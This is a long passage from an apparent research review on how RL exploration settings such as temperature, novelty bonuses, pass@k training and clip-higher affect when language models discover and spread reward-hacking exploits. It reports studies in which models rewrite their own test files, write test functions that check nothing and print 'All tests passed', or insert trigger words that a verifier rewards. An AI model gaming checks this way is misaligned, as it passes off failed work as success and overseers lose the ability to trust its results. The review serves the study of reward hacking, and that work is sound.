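| Certainty reward | Peak at 0.8 | End at 0.8 | Peak at 1.2 | End at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.1% | 12.8% | 15.8% | 11.0% |
| Token entropy | 15.9% | 12.8% | 15.2% | 11.7% |
| Trajectory entropy | 15.2% | 12.9% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| Probability disparity | 15.6% | 13.4% | 15.6% | 11.8% |

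The runs at 1.2 ended 0.8 to 1.8 points lower with all four rewards. With self-certainty as the reward, answers ended at under 600 tokens at 1.2 and about 985 at 0.8. Jin and colleagues conclude that more exploration doesn't solve the underlying reward hacking. They still recommend a high temperature for anyone who uses these rewards briefly at the start of training. The peaks give that advice only mixed support, since the peak at 1.2 was higher with two rewards, lower with one and the same with the fourth.

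This is evidence that a higher temperature can make the outcome of reward hacking worse, but it is little evidence about how temperature affects the discovery of exploits. Every answer has some certainty score, so the model could move gradually towards shorter and more confident answers without first finding a rare trick. The study also didn't count exploits or report when they reached half of the rollouts. The gaps in final accuracy are small, each setting appears to have had one run, and the runs may have ended at different steps.

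*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) offers a rough way to predict when a model will start using a rare exploit. The researchers trained a small model against language-model judges that sometimes accept empty answers, such as a lone opening brace. Exploitation began sooner when the starting model produced more rewarded exploits per step, and the number of steps before it began was roughly inversely proportional to that rate. If the same relationship held for changes in temperature, tripling an exploit's probability would cut the number of steps to about a third. But the researchers changed the rate by fine-tuning and kept the temperature at 1.0.

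Their figures also suggest that a modest increase in temperature may not be enough for an exploit to take hold. Before fine-tuning, only 19 of 174,760 answers contained any of the 14 exploits they studied, or about 0.03 answers per step of 256 rollouts. In their main runs, no exploit took hold with fewer than 1.92 rewarded exploit answers per step. If the 19 answers were sampled at a temperature of 1.0, and a single binary choice determines whether an answer contains an exploit, a temperature of 1.2 would raise the rate to about 0.13 per step. Reaching 1.92 per step would require a temperature of about 1.9, even if the judge accepted every exploit.

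Once an exploit is the model's most likely answer, a higher temperature makes the model produce it less often. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested a seven-billion-parameter model that had learned to rewrite its own test file. The model hacked in 96.3% of answers when it always chose the most likely token and in 85.0% at a temperature of 1. Temperature had little effect on a three-billion-parameter model with a different exploit.

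A low evaluation temperature can hide an exploit while it is rare and exaggerate its share once it dominates, so hacking rates need to be compared at the same temperature. The choice of temperature may matter more in long runs, because Zhou and colleagues found that it affects mathematics scores more strongly as training proceeds.

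## Bonuses for novel or unlikely answers

An exploration bonus adds reward for answers that are surprising, rare or different from the model's other answers. Most designs add the bonus only when the verifier accepts the answer, so the model can't get it for nonsense. But the verifier also accepts exploits, and a rare exploit may then receive more reward than a common legitimate solution. The papers that introduce the main designs report no counts of exploits, so the claims about exploits below are inferences from the formulas.

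### Surprise measured by perplexity

An obvious approach is to count how often the model has given each kind of answer and reward the uncommon kinds. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) tried this by turning each solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and sorting the embeddings into cells. Most solutions landed in the same cell or neighboring ones, so the counts barely distinguished them.

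Their method, curiosity-driven exploration (CDE), uses the model's surprise at its own answer instead. For an answer of T tokens, the surprise is

B = −(1/T) Σ log p_t

where p_t is the probability the model gave to token t. This is the logarithm of the answer's perplexity. Entropy at a position is the same whichever token the model samples, but B is high only if the model sampled unlikely tokens. The new reward is

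r_new = r + ω min(|r|/κ, αB)

where r is the verifier's reward, α scales the bonus, κ caps it at a fraction of r, and ω is a weight that falls during training. If a failed answer scores 0, the cap is also 0 and the answer gets no bonus. If it scores −1, a surprising failure gets a smaller penalty than a confident one, but the total stays negative.

Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 48.2% accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks with GRPO and 50.6% with the bonus. The gain depended on removing the bonus later in training. With a constant ω, accuracy was again 48.2%, and the best result came from keeping ω high at first and then dropping it abruptly.

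Averaging over all tokens dilutes the effect of a single rare token. A one-in-a-thousand token that begins an exploit has a surprise of 6.9 nats but adds only 0.007 to B in a 1,000-token answer. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) uses only the 100 most surprising tokens in each accepted answer, which made the differences within a group 10 to 15 times larger. It also measures surprise with a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. Under CDE, an exploit becomes less surprising as the model learns to use it, whereas with a frozen copy, the exploit would still look more novel than an honest answer in the same group after it had become common.

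### Distance between internal representations

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, measure novelty with hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They average the last layer's hidden states over an answer to get a vector h, then compare it with the vectors of the other answers in the group:

b_i = h_iᵀ M⁻¹ h_i, where M = λI + Σ h_j h_jᵀ

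The sum runs over every answer in the group, I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive constant. The bonus b_i lies between 0 and 1, and is large when h_i points in a direction that few other answers share. If n answers have identical vectors of length 1, at right angles to all the others, each gets a bonus of 1/(λ + n). With λ close to zero, the bonus is about 1/6 when six answers share a vector and about 1 when only one answer has it.

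In runs with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the bonus preserved or improved pass@k at large k, where plain GRPO fell below the base model. On the 2024 AIME, the bonus-trained model did as well with 80 attempts as the GRPO-trained model did with 256. The bonus-trained model's answers were also less likely under the base model than the GRPO-trained model's answers were, which suggests that training with the bonus did more than concentrate probability on the base model's most likely answers.

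This bonus also goes to failed answers, so it could affect discovery directly. Even when all 16 rollouts in a group fail, the bonus makes their rewards differ, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies tiny differences. If 15 answers earn the same bonus and an unusual one earns slightly more, the unusual one gets an advantage of +3.87, as large as a single passing answer would get among 15 failures. Training could therefore make an unusual behavior more likely before the verifier has ever rewarded it.

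However, most unusual failures don't lead to anything useful. Tuyls and colleagues saw a sign of this when they used the same novelty measure to choose among finished answers from an untrained model. Choosing this way took fewer attempts to find correct answers than choosing at random, except when the answers were sampled at high temperature. The researchers suspect that incoherent answers scored as novel without being correct.

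### Diversity among accepted answers

DIVER, which Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, pays only for accepted answers. It has two measures of diversity. One is the average difference in wording between an answer and the rest of its group, and the other is the share of an answer's formulas that appear in no other answer. For an accepted answer with diversity d, the reward is

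r_new = r + λ min(d, σ)

σ caps the bonus, and λ is a weight that shrinks during training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 43.1% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with DIVER using both measures, and 40.7% when trained with GRPO with clip-higher. On the 2025 AIME, DIVER's pass@32 was 50.0%, 6.7 points (two problems) above a method that controls entropy at the token level.

*ExTra* (2026) compares each answer with the others in its current group and with earlier answers to the same prompt. It keeps a separate memory for each prompt, so a hand-written run_tests() that worked on hundreds of prompts could count as new on each of them. ExTra adds the novelty bonus after GRPO normalizes the rewards, so dividing by the standard deviation cannot magnify the bonus.

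Answers can differ in wording or formulas and still use the same method. In *Rewarding the Rare*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a larger language model to sort the answers in each group by overall strategy. They then divide each answer's advantage by f^α, where f is the number of answers in the group with the same strategy and α is between 0 and 1. They do this for failed answers too, so a common mistake gets a smaller penalty than a unique one. On AIME problems, the average height of the pass@k curve up to k = 64 was 0.160 for Qwen2.5-7B trained this way, compared with 0.116 when trained with GRPO and 0.131 before training.

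### Extra reward for unlikely accepted answers

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, studied theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They ranked the correct proofs in each group by how likely the model had been to write them, and found that GRPO almost never raised the probability of the least likely ones. Their unlikeliness reward reduces the reward for likely proofs:

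r_new = r (1 − 0.25 (G − rank)/G)

G is the group size, and rank runs from 1 for the most likely answer to G for the least likely. In a group of 32, an accepted answer receives a reward of 0.76 if it is the most likely and 1 if it is the least likely, while a failed answer receives 0. The method first drops groups in which every answer passes or every answer fails, so the adjustment alone never determines the direction of an update.

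The untrained model solved 7,707 of 9,600 training theorems with 32 attempts at each. During training, it solved 7,860 with GRPO and 8,065 with the best version of the new method. That version also had a stronger KL penalty and used each batch twice, and those two changes alone brought the total to 8,008, so they account for much of the gain. Using a batch twice helps because likely proofs reach the clipping limit first, so more of the later updates go to unlikely ones.

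### Training on pass@k

Pass@k training makes pass@k itself the objective. For a prompt with a single-attempt pass rate of p, the chain rule gives

∇pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p

Ordinary training follows ∇p, so the factor in front of it is the relative weight that pass@k training gives each prompt. With k = 8, this factor is about 7.5 for a prompt the model solves 1% of the time and 0.06 for one it solves half the time, so the update concentrates on hard prompts. According to *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026), this can reduce accuracy on single attempts, because all prompts share the same model parameters and an update that helps the hard ones can harm others.

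The ratio of about 120 between these two factors overstates the shift, because ∇p is itself small when the model rarely succeeds. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that ordinary training gives each prompt an effective weight of p(1 − p). Multiplying this by the factor above gives kp(1 − p)^k:

| Share of attempts that pass | Ordinary training | Pass@8 training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.074 |
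| 11% | 0.098 | 0.346 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.016 |

Pass@8 training thus gives the 1% prompt nearly five times the weight of the 50% prompt, whereas ordinary training gives it about a twenty-fifth.

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, apply the idea to GRPO. They consider every possible set of k answers from a group and count a set as a success if any answer in it passes. If F is the share of sets with no passing answer, each passing answer gets an advantage of

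√(F / (1 − F))

In a group of 16 answers with k = 8, a passing answer's advantage is +1.00 if it is the only pass, +0.20 if it is one of four and +0.009 if it is one of eight. With nine or more passes, every set of eight answers contains at least one pass, so all advantages are zero.

On logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 12.9% accuracy with ordinary training, 17.9% with pass@k training, and 30.8% with pass@k training followed by ordinary training. Much of the gain from the two-stage training came from cryptography puzzles, one of seven categories, where accuracy was 96.9%, compared with 1.2% after ordinary training alone. The benefit was much smaller for a 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 45.2%, 44.5% and 46.8%, in the same order.

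Pass@k training does not favor a rare answer over a common one to the same prompt, since all passing answers get the same advantage. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that, with a KL penalty, the best policy for pass@k keeps accepted answers in the same proportions as in the reference model. The risk is that pass@k training gives extra weight to prompts that the model can rarely solve honestly. If only an exploit passes on such a prompt, training gives it extra reinforcement while it is rare. The weight falls as the exploit spreads, because pass@k treats the prompt as solved. Pass@k training could therefore amplify the exploit faster than ordinary training at first and more slowly later. In the two-stage recipe, the ordinary training that follows would remove this later slowdown.

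### Gaming the bonus and gaming the verifier

Papers on exploration bonuses use "reward hacking" for two failures. In the more common one, the model collects novelty bonuses without giving better answers. Dai and colleagues warn of answers with high perplexity but low quality, and the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that a model can inflate its novelty score under CDE by writing incoherent text.

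DIVER's developers observed this failure when they gave the bonus to all answers, or only to failed ones. Answers became much longer, because longer answers received larger diversity bonuses, and test accuracy fell sharply. When all answers received the bonus, a length penalty stopped this growth but did not restore accuracy. Restricting the bonus to accepted answers avoided both problems.

Capping a bonus and giving it only to accepted answers does not always prevent models from exploiting it. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tested a bonus for text that a reference model finds likely, the opposite of a novelty bonus. The bonus was capped and went only to accepted answers, yet average length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens, the text became repetitive, and a quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

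In the second failure, the model games the verifier, and the bonus helps it find or learn the exploit. Caps and clipping do little against this, because they limit the size of the bonus without checking whether the model did the task. Restricting the bonus to accepted answers doesn't help either, because the verifier accepts the exploit. Hu, Zhang and colleagues offer a proof that any policy that is optimal with DIVER's bonus is also optimal without it. But "optimal" means earning the highest reward from the verifier, and a policy that always uses an exploit would also earn that reward.

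The distinction matters less in Lean, which He and colleagues treat as a perfect verifier. If every accepted proof is valid, a rare one is worth reinforcing. Test suites for code are less reliable. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) asked language models to write patches that pass a task's tests but behave differently from the reference solution. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%.

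### One exploit among six honest answers

Suppose seven of 16 rollouts pass a test suite. Six are honest solutions that share a method, and one is an exploit. Without a bonus, GRPO gives each of the seven an advantage of +1.13. The table compares this with two kinds of bonus. The first is the strategy weighting from *Rewarding the Rare* with α = 1, assuming the judge classifies the exploit as a separate strategy. The second adds a novelty bonus of 0.2 to the exploit's reward and nothing to the rewards of the honest solutions.

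| Method | Each honest answer | All six honest answers | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.13 | +6.80 | +1.13 |
| Strategy weighting | +0.19 | +1.13 | +1.13 |
| Novelty bonus of 0.2 | +1.07 | +6.44 | +1.46 |

Both bonuses favor the exploit because it is the rarest accepted answer in this group. Strategy weighting gives it six times the advantage of an honest answer, so it gets as much reinforcement as the six honest answers combined. The novelty bonus also gives it a larger advantage than any single honest answer, but the six honest answers together still get over four times as much reinforcement.

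The novelty bonus has a stronger effect when every rollout passes. With 15 honest answers and one exploit, plain GRPO gives every answer an advantage of zero. If the honest answers all earn the same bonus and the exploit earns even a slightly larger one, the exploit's advantage becomes +3.87 and each honest answer's becomes −0.26. Lowering the cap on the bonus would not change these values, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the bonus. A model that already solves a task reliably could therefore learn an exploit that plain GRPO would not have reinforced.

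Some designs keep normalization from magnifying an exploit's bonus. He et al. drop groups in which every answer passes, and strategy weighting leaves an advantage of zero unchanged. In ExTra, the exploit's extra advantage is no larger than the bonus itself. DIVER lacks this protection because it adds its bonus before normalization.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes ordinary training as a filter that changes the total probability of accepted answers but not their probabilities relative to each other. If so, a model would mostly inherit its exploits from the base model in their original proportions, although the paper finds exceptions for exploits that work across many prompts. A bonus for rare answers is designed to change the relative probabilities of accepted answers.

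Whether a bonus treats an exploit as rare also depends on how it measures novelty. Suppose that an honest solution has 1,000 tokens with an average surprise of 0.3 nats. An exploit has 50 tokens, the first with a probability of one in a thousand and the rest with the same 0.3 average. CDE averages surprise over tokens, which gives 0.43 for the exploit and 0.30 for the honest solution, so it favors the exploit. The unlikeliness reward uses the probability of the whole answer, which falls with each additional token. The much shorter exploit would therefore rank as the most likely answer in its group and earn the smallest reward.

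VEPO, the training method in *The Illusion of Diversity*, would also favor the honest solution here. It adds an entropy bonus that counts only accepted answers and reinforces each in proportion to −(1 + log p), where p is the probability of the whole answer. The honest solution would get about 15 times as much extra reinforcement as the exploit. This advantage comes entirely from the honest solution being longer, and it would disappear if the exploit were a fake test function at the end of a long answer.

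Bonuses based on rarity within the group also disfavor an exploit once it is common. If ten rollouts used the exploit and one solved the problem honestly, strategy weighting would give the honest answer ten times the advantage of each exploit. Such a bonus could help an exploit survive while it is rare but still delay the onset of hacking.

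## How a rare exploit becomes common

A rare exploit spreads slowly at first because training can reinforce it only when the model happens to sample it. Each increase in its probability means the model is likely to sample it again sooner, so the spread speeds up. Most of the delay before hacking becomes common therefore comes while the exploit is still rare, and settings that change how often the model samples it, such as temperature, should matter more than clip-higher. Experiments with planted exploits fit this account fairly well. They also show that some exploits die out because honest solutions spread first.

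### The wait for the first exploit

If an exploit has base rate p, a step with N rollouts contains it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, the pass@k formula. The average wait for the first occurrence is one divided by this probability. When p is 0.0001, a step with 256 rollouts has a 2.5% chance of containing the exploit, so the average wait is about 40 steps. With 1,024 rollouts, the chance is 9.7% and the wait is about 10 steps.

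The wait also varies a lot between runs with identical settings. If the average is 40 steps, half of all runs find the exploit within about 27 steps, but one in ten needs more than 90. This randomness may explain why some exploits appear in only some repetitions of an experiment. Gupta and Joshi describe 10 runs that used the same language-model judge and differed only in their random seeds. Five of them collapsed, mostly into giving empty answers.

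The verifier also has to accept the exploit. Lyu and colleagues combine the three quantities into a measure that they call exposure:

exposure = N × p × f

where f is the share of the exploit's samples that the verifier accepts. Exposure is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. One or more exploits took hold in 12 of their main runs, and the first to do so was always the one with the highest exposure. The exploit that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of the 12.

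In these runs, the model produced between 234 and 804 rewarded examples of an exploit before the exploit took hold. Lyu and colleagues define taking hold as a lasting rise of at least five percentage points in the exploit's share of answers.

### Growth after the first exploit

Training reinforces an exploit more strongly when fewer of the other rollouts in its group pass. In a group of 16, the exploit's advantage is about +3.9 when it is the only pass and about +0.9 when eight honest solutions also pass.

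Lyu and colleagues tested this by training on hard and easy problems with the same judges and starting models. The judges accepted about 20% of answers on the hard problems and 61% to 67% on the easy ones. In groups of eight, an accepted exploit therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. In seven of 12 matched pairs of runs, an exploit took hold only on the hard problems, and the reverse never happened. The two sets of problems came partly from different sources, which could account for some of the difference.

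If a single token decides whether a rollout uses the exploit, and training multiplies that token's probability by the same factor at every step, the probability grows from 0.001 to 0.5 in 35 steps at a factor of 1.2 and in 26 steps at 1.28. Within one batch, ordinary clipping stops raising a token's probability once it has grown by a factor of 1.2, and clip-higher stops at 1.28.

The calculation assumes that every batch contains the exploit, but at a probability of 0.001, 77% of batches with 256 rollouts don't. If the probability grows only in steps that sample the exploit, it takes about 51 steps on average to rise from 0.001 to 0.5, instead of 35, including the wait for the first sample. Starting from 0.0001, it takes about 270 steps instead of 47, and from 0.00001, about 2,400. For very rare exploits, the time in this model is almost inversely proportional to the base rate. In the runs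 by Lyu and colleagues, the time was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, which also depends on how often the judge accepts the exploit.

Early in amplification, the model has to find the exploit by chance several times. After the first sample raises the exploit's probability from 0.0001 to 0.00012, the model needs another 33 steps on average to find it again.

### Which settings affect which stage

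The same model gives a rough comparison of the settings. The exploit starts at 0.0001, and each row changes one setting from the first row:

| Setting | Average wait for first exploit | Average time to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 256 rollouts, temperature 1.0, factor 1.2 | 40 steps | about 270 steps |
| 1,024 rollouts | 10 steps | about 95 steps |
| Temperature 1.2 | 9 steps | about 95 steps |
| Clip-higher (factor 1.28) | 40 steps | about 200 steps |

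More rollouts and a higher temperature shorten both the time until the model first samples the exploit and the time between later samples of it. Clip-higher doesn't affect the time to the first sample, and it helps the exploit become common only by letting each success raise the exploit's probability more.

The model is crude, and it probably exaggerates the effect of more rollouts. An update usually averages over the whole batch, so a single exploit among 1,024 rollouts has less weight than one among 256. The temperature row leaves out spoiled answers and importance weights, and the clip-higher row assumes that every success raises the token's probability to the clipping limit.

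Among the other controls, an entropy bonus can affect an exploit's probability before the model first samples it, but the effect is weak when the exploit is very rare. Pass@k training and bonuses given only for accepted answers mainly affect how much training amplifies the exploit after that first sample.

An exploit's probability can also fall between samples, because updates on other rollouts change the same weights. At a probability of 0.0001, the model samples the exploit about once in 40 steps, and each success raises that probability by 20%. If other updates lowered it by more than about 0.5% per step, it would shrink on average even though the verifier rewarded the exploit every time. At 0.001, it would shrink only if those losses exceeded about 4% per step. There may therefore be a probability below which exploits tend to disappear. Settings that preserve unlikely behavior would lower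 that threshold, even if they never made an exploit more likely.

### Planted words with different base rates

The clearest measurements of how the base rate affects timing come from the forest stories by Prime Intellect. "Tuesday" was one of six secretly rewarded words, each tested in its own run of 100 steps with 128 stories per step:

| Rewarded word | Base rate | Expected stories with the word per step | Steps until half of stories had it |
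|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | more than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 2 | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 107 | 0 |

The rarer the word, the more steps a further drop in frequency adds. "Midnight" was a fifth as common as "forgotten" and took seven more steps. "Copper" was a fifth as common as "midnight" and took 27 more. "Tuesday" was half as common as "copper" and took at least 55 more. This is roughly what one would expect if most of the steps for the rarest words are spent waiting for the model to sample them. Only the almost identical times for "copper" and "ocean" suggest that the relationship flattens below a base rate of 1%, as Prime Intellect describes it.

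The base rates are uncertain. All six are multiples of 1/640, so Prime Intellect probably estimated them from 640 stories. If so, "Tuesday" appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. For a word that appeared once in 640 stories, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 0.004% to 0.87%, so the order of the three rarest words could be partly due to chance.

In a second set of experiments, the model wrote short texts under formatting rules, such as a set number of sentences or no commas. It earned a visible reward for following the rules and a hidden reward for using the word "silver". When it had to follow every rule to earn any visible reward, it almost never did, and "silver" appeared in half of the texts after 38 steps. When the only rule was one it always followed, "silver" took 47 steps to reach that level. With seven rules and credit for the share it followed, the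 visible reward rose gradually from 0.72 to 0.90, and "silver" took 77 steps.

GRPO's normalization may explain this. If all rollouts in a group earn the same visible reward, whether zero or full marks, their advantages depend only on the hidden reward. If the visible reward varies too, the advantages also depend on the intended task. When Prime Intellect also banned the letter v, which "silver" contains, the word spread faster because the ban made the visible reward harder to improve. These appear to be single runs, so small differences in timing mean little.

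Telling a model to avoid a topic can make a related exploit easier to sample. When a system prompt told the model not to write about metals, use of "silver" began rising sharply at step 41, compared with step 64 without a system prompt. In a three-billion-parameter model, the rise began at step 53 with the prompt and step 66 without it. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals made related words more likely, although the prompt never named "silver".

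### Whether rarity protects against an exploit

Prime Intellect concludes from the forest stories that no exploit is rare enough to be safe, and that rare ones just take longer to spread. The experiment doesn't test this claim for very rare exploits. At its measured base rate, even "Tuesday" appeared in a batch about once every five steps, so training had plenty of chances to reinforce it. A word with a base rate of one in a million would have appeared about once every 7,800 steps. It might still spread eventually, but a 100-step run is too short to show that.

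In other experiments, some exploits never spread. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted four biases in a language-model judge, which gave a bonus for specific words, blessings, self-praise or a certain format. They trained a four-billion-parameter model with each bias on two tasks, instruction following and health questions. Hacking began between steps 68 and 478 in six of the eight runs. It never began in the other two, where they suspect the model produced the rewarded behavior too rarely.

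In the same study, the model learned to exploit a bias sooner if the rewarded behavior tended to appear in good answers during the first 60 steps, probably because training on the task reinforced the behavior along with the good answers. Self-praise occurred more often in poor answers, and the model took more than 450 steps to exploit the bias toward it on each of the two tasks.

Once a behavior began to spread, its speed depended mainly on how hard it was to produce. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model for each behavior, it produced the format in 66% of attempts and the others in at least 95%. In training, the format's share took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. A planted word is about as easy to produce as an exploit can be, so results from the forest stories may underestimate how long a complicated exploit takes to become common.

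Earlier training on examples of an exploit can remove any protection its rarity offered. Gupta and Joshi report that six models were trained on another model's solutions, only 1.2% of which contained hacks. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can then raise a low rate of hacking even on tasks outside the training. In *Countdown-Code*, Qwen3-8B hacked about 3% of the time on a separate set of programming problems after fine-tuning and 17% of the time after reinforcement learning.

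Whether a rare exploit stays rare in a given run depends on its base rate, the number of rollouts, the length of training and the learning rate. Deng and colleagues found that a higher initial hacking rate did not always mean an earlier onset, so the base rate alone is not a reliable guide.

### Triggers that help or hurt the task

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an exploit competes with honest learning. Their models added decimal numbers, and the verifier accepted every correct answer as well as any answer, right or wrong, that contained a chosen trigger word. Each step drew 256 rollouts in groups of four.

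Qwen3-1.7B-Base reached 85.6% accuracy with a correct verifier and 64.3% when the word "Certainly" triggered the reward. The model learned to open its answers with "Certainly" and then solved the problem more or less normally. Once nearly every answer contained the trigger, every rollout earned the reward, so all advantages were zero and learning stopped. When "python" was the trigger, accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model had learned to write Python-like code and make up the output, so each reward for the trigger also reinforced a method that gave wrong answers.

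To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over all answers y that contain trigger t

A* is the advantage an answer would have if the verifier made no mistakes. C is positive if answers with the trigger are better than average and negative if they are worse.

They then ran 51 experiments with a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of them show the main pattern:

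| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Both phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread, and accuracy stalled. Of the two phrases with a negative conditional advantage, the more frequent one also spread and ruined the model, which ended up repeating its prompt. The less frequent one faded away, and the model learned almost as well as with a correct verifier.

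Gupta and Joshi summarize these results by saying that accuracy loss follows initial frequency multiplied by conditional advantage. Egashira and colleagues name the two factors but don't multiply them, and the product doesn't explain the table. One of the phrases "let me verify" and "reason step by" disappeared and the other took over, yet the product is small and negative for both (−0.008 and −0.017, respectively). A threshold fits better, where a harmful trigger spreads only if it is common enough to outpace honest learning.

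A frequency of 5% is also much higher than that of most exploits. At that rate, a batch of 256 rollouts contains about 13 examples, so these runs had no discovery stage. The exploit was rarer in an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which never wrote "python" during training. It therefore never learned that the verifier would reward the word, and its accuracy rose much as it did with a correct verifier.

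Making the verifier less consistent also weakened the exploit. When "python" received an undeserved reward only 80% of the time, the Qwen model began to collapse but started to recover after about step 100. At 50%, it no longer exploited the trigger. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that was too low, but that measure uses the true reward, which stayed the same. A simpler explanation is that the exploit passed only half the time. The model initially solved about 20% of the problems honestly, so the exploit was the better option at first, but the honest success rate could rise above 50% before the exploit had spread.

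An exploit is hard to remove once it is common. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with a correct one at regular intervals. Using the correct verifier every tenth step largely prevented the stall in accuracy, but preventing the collapse with "python" required it every second step. In most cases the model learned to solve the problems but kept using the trigger.

### When exploits outgrow correct answers

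Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a condition for an exploit to gain on correct answers. They divide all possible answers into correct ones (G), accepted but wrong ones (H) and rejected ones (N). Let p be the probability that an answer is accepted and q the share of accepted answers that are exploits. The log-odds of an exploit, log(q/(1 − q)), then change at the rate

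p(1 − p) [(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖²]

where s_G is the direction in which to change the model's weights to raise the log-probability of correct answers fastest, and s_H and s_N are the same for the other two groups.

The second term in the brackets, which Moya and colleagues call hack bias, is never negative. It grows with q because a larger share of the update comes from exploits. The first term, which they call correctness-to-hack leakage, can have either sign. It is positive if the changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor exploits over correct answers.

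In the tabular model from the earlier section on entropy, each of the three groups is a single action with its own logit, so the formula's first term is −1 and its second is 2q. The exploit gains on correct answers only if q is above one half, so whichever is more common at the start ends up dominating. A rare exploit can overtake a common correct answer only if something breaks this symmetry. For example, the exploit might pass on prompts where the model produces almost no correct answers, it might carry over from one prompt to many others, or it might become easier to produce as the model learns the task.

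In a real model, which shares weights between answers, correctness can decline at a lower starting share of exploits. Moya and colleagues trained a simple policy with fixed features from three starting points, where exploits made up 10%, 30% or 50% of accepted answers. Correctness improved along with the reward at 10%, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell throughout at 50%. In the 30% case, anyone who stopped monitoring during the early rise would have missed the decline.

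They saw the same decline in a language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace every digit in a sequence, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a mixture containing 30% correct answers and 30% copied hints. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

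The analysis leaves out discovery. It follows the exact average update, in which even an exploit with a one-in-a-billion probability has some influence, but a real run gets no signal from an exploit it never samples. The condition therefore describes which way the balance moves once there are many samples, and it can change as the weights change.

Moya and colleagues also prove that any correction using only the policy and the verifier's scores will, in some cases, fail to reduce exploits without also reducing correct answers, because the scores don't distinguish accepted answers that are right from those that are wrong. An entropy bonus is such a correction, so no coefficient can guarantee that it will favor honest solutions over exploits. Checking whether some of the accepted answers are actually correct supplies the missing information. When the researchers checked a quarter of them and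 used the results to adjust the updates, the digit model answered 95.2% of test prompts correctly.

### Exploits that fail before they succeed

An exploit may need several attempts before the verifier accepts it. In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems of medium and high difficulty. The models could write their own run_tests(), and a version that passed earned full reward. Both models went through the same three phases in all five repetitions.

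For about the first 10 steps, many rollouts rewrote the tests but gained little, because the model filled its test function with specific checks that its own faulty solution then failed. From then until about step 25, the model mostly stopped rewriting the tests and tried to solve the problems, usually without success. It then returned to rewriting the tests, using a function that checked nothing and printed a message such as "All tests passed". By the end of training, Phi-4-mini hacked on 99.9% of test problems and Llama-3.2-3B on 78.9%. Without access to the tests, Phi-4-mini solved 1.2% of the problems, compared with 15.2% for a copy trained without the loophole.

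The models often tried the first version of the exploit from the start, but it rarely passed, while the second version was rare at first and passed reliably. A count of attempted hacks would have overstated the danger in the first 10 steps and made the fall that followed look like a success for honest training. Wu and Tang suggest that the period of honest attempts taught the models what kind of output would pass, but they don't test this directly. The second version may instead have been so rare that the models needed more samples to find it.

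Two experiments tested whether a shortage of honest reward drives the return to hacking. In the first, which used easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never went back to rewriting the tests, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, did go back. The second experiment limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update. As the limit fell from 50 to 10, both models returned to hacking sooner, although the loophole had not changed.

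Exploration settings could affect this rebound in opposite ways. During the retreat, failed attempts make the model less likely to start writing a test function, which is also how the successful exploit starts. Clip-Cov could keep the model from abandoning test functions, while more varied sampling could produce honest solutions that compete with the exploit. Wu and Tang did not vary temperature, clipping or entropy, so their runs do not show which effect would be stronger.

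## Training runs in which exploration settings changed reward hacking

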